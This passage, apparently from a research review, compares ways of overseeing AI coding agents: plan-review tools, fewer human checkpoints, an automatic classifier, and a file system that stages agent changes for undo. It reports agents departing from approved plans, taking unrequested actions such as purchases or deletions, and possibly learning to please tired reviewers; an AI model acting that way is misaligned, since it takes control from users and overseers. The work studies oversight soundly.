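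Felder and colleagues then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that divides a plan into parts and shows the agent's assumptions, its decisions and the tests the finished work should pass. The developer can question an assumption or comment on one part, and then see how the agent revised it. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Waypoint, more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the plan, but took longer to review it.

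More comments about the substance of a plan are a good sign that users are reading it closely. Users' feeling of control is weaker evidence, because Yan's participants also felt in control while approving actions nobody had asked for. Questions about an AI's assumptions, which Ghosh and colleagues tested on writing plans, are another way to encourage closer reading.

Approving a plan can't replace later checks, because an agent may not follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given. Poor plans also led to worse results than no plan. A user who approves a sensible plan may still need a warning before the agent deletes something the plan didn't mention.

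### Fewer human checkpoints or more software checks

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for keeping people involved but asking them less often and giving them better information. In their view, overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills it requires, because people who mostly click "approve" get little practice at the work they are supposed to judge. And if developers train later models on careless approvals, those models may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept.

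Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an agent act freely within set limits, having a person review each logical unit of work as a whole once the agent finishes it, and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps. They also recommend that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and practice regularly without AI. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it does not show that these measures would help people catch more harmful agent actions.

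The main evidence for software checks is Anthropic's comparison, in which auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. By the earlier rule for placing checks, human approval that catches so few errors is seldom worth requiring. Software is also unaffected by fatigue, and auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks for anything that does not require human judgment, and Anthropic keeps human review for high-stakes changes. They differ more on the actions in between, such as an unrequested purchase of $25, where the right decision depends on what the user wanted. The evidence does not settle who should judge these actions. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of its overreach cases and Yan's participants approved 40% of theirs, but the rates can't be compared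 directly because the cases were so different. Still, these results are no reason to assume that people judge such actions better than a classifier does.

If an agent's actions were reversible, people would have fewer decisions to make in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews all remaining changes at the end. Because a leak can't be undone, the software prompts the user in advance only about sensitive files, such as those containing passwords.

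Agents using this system noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user less. Whether people would notice these three problems in a final review is still unknown.

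If the user reviews only the final result, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm some steps along the way. The lawyer's agent could therefore search and draft in a private folder without asking, stop to show the lawyer the decisions it plans to cite, and stop again before it files the brief.
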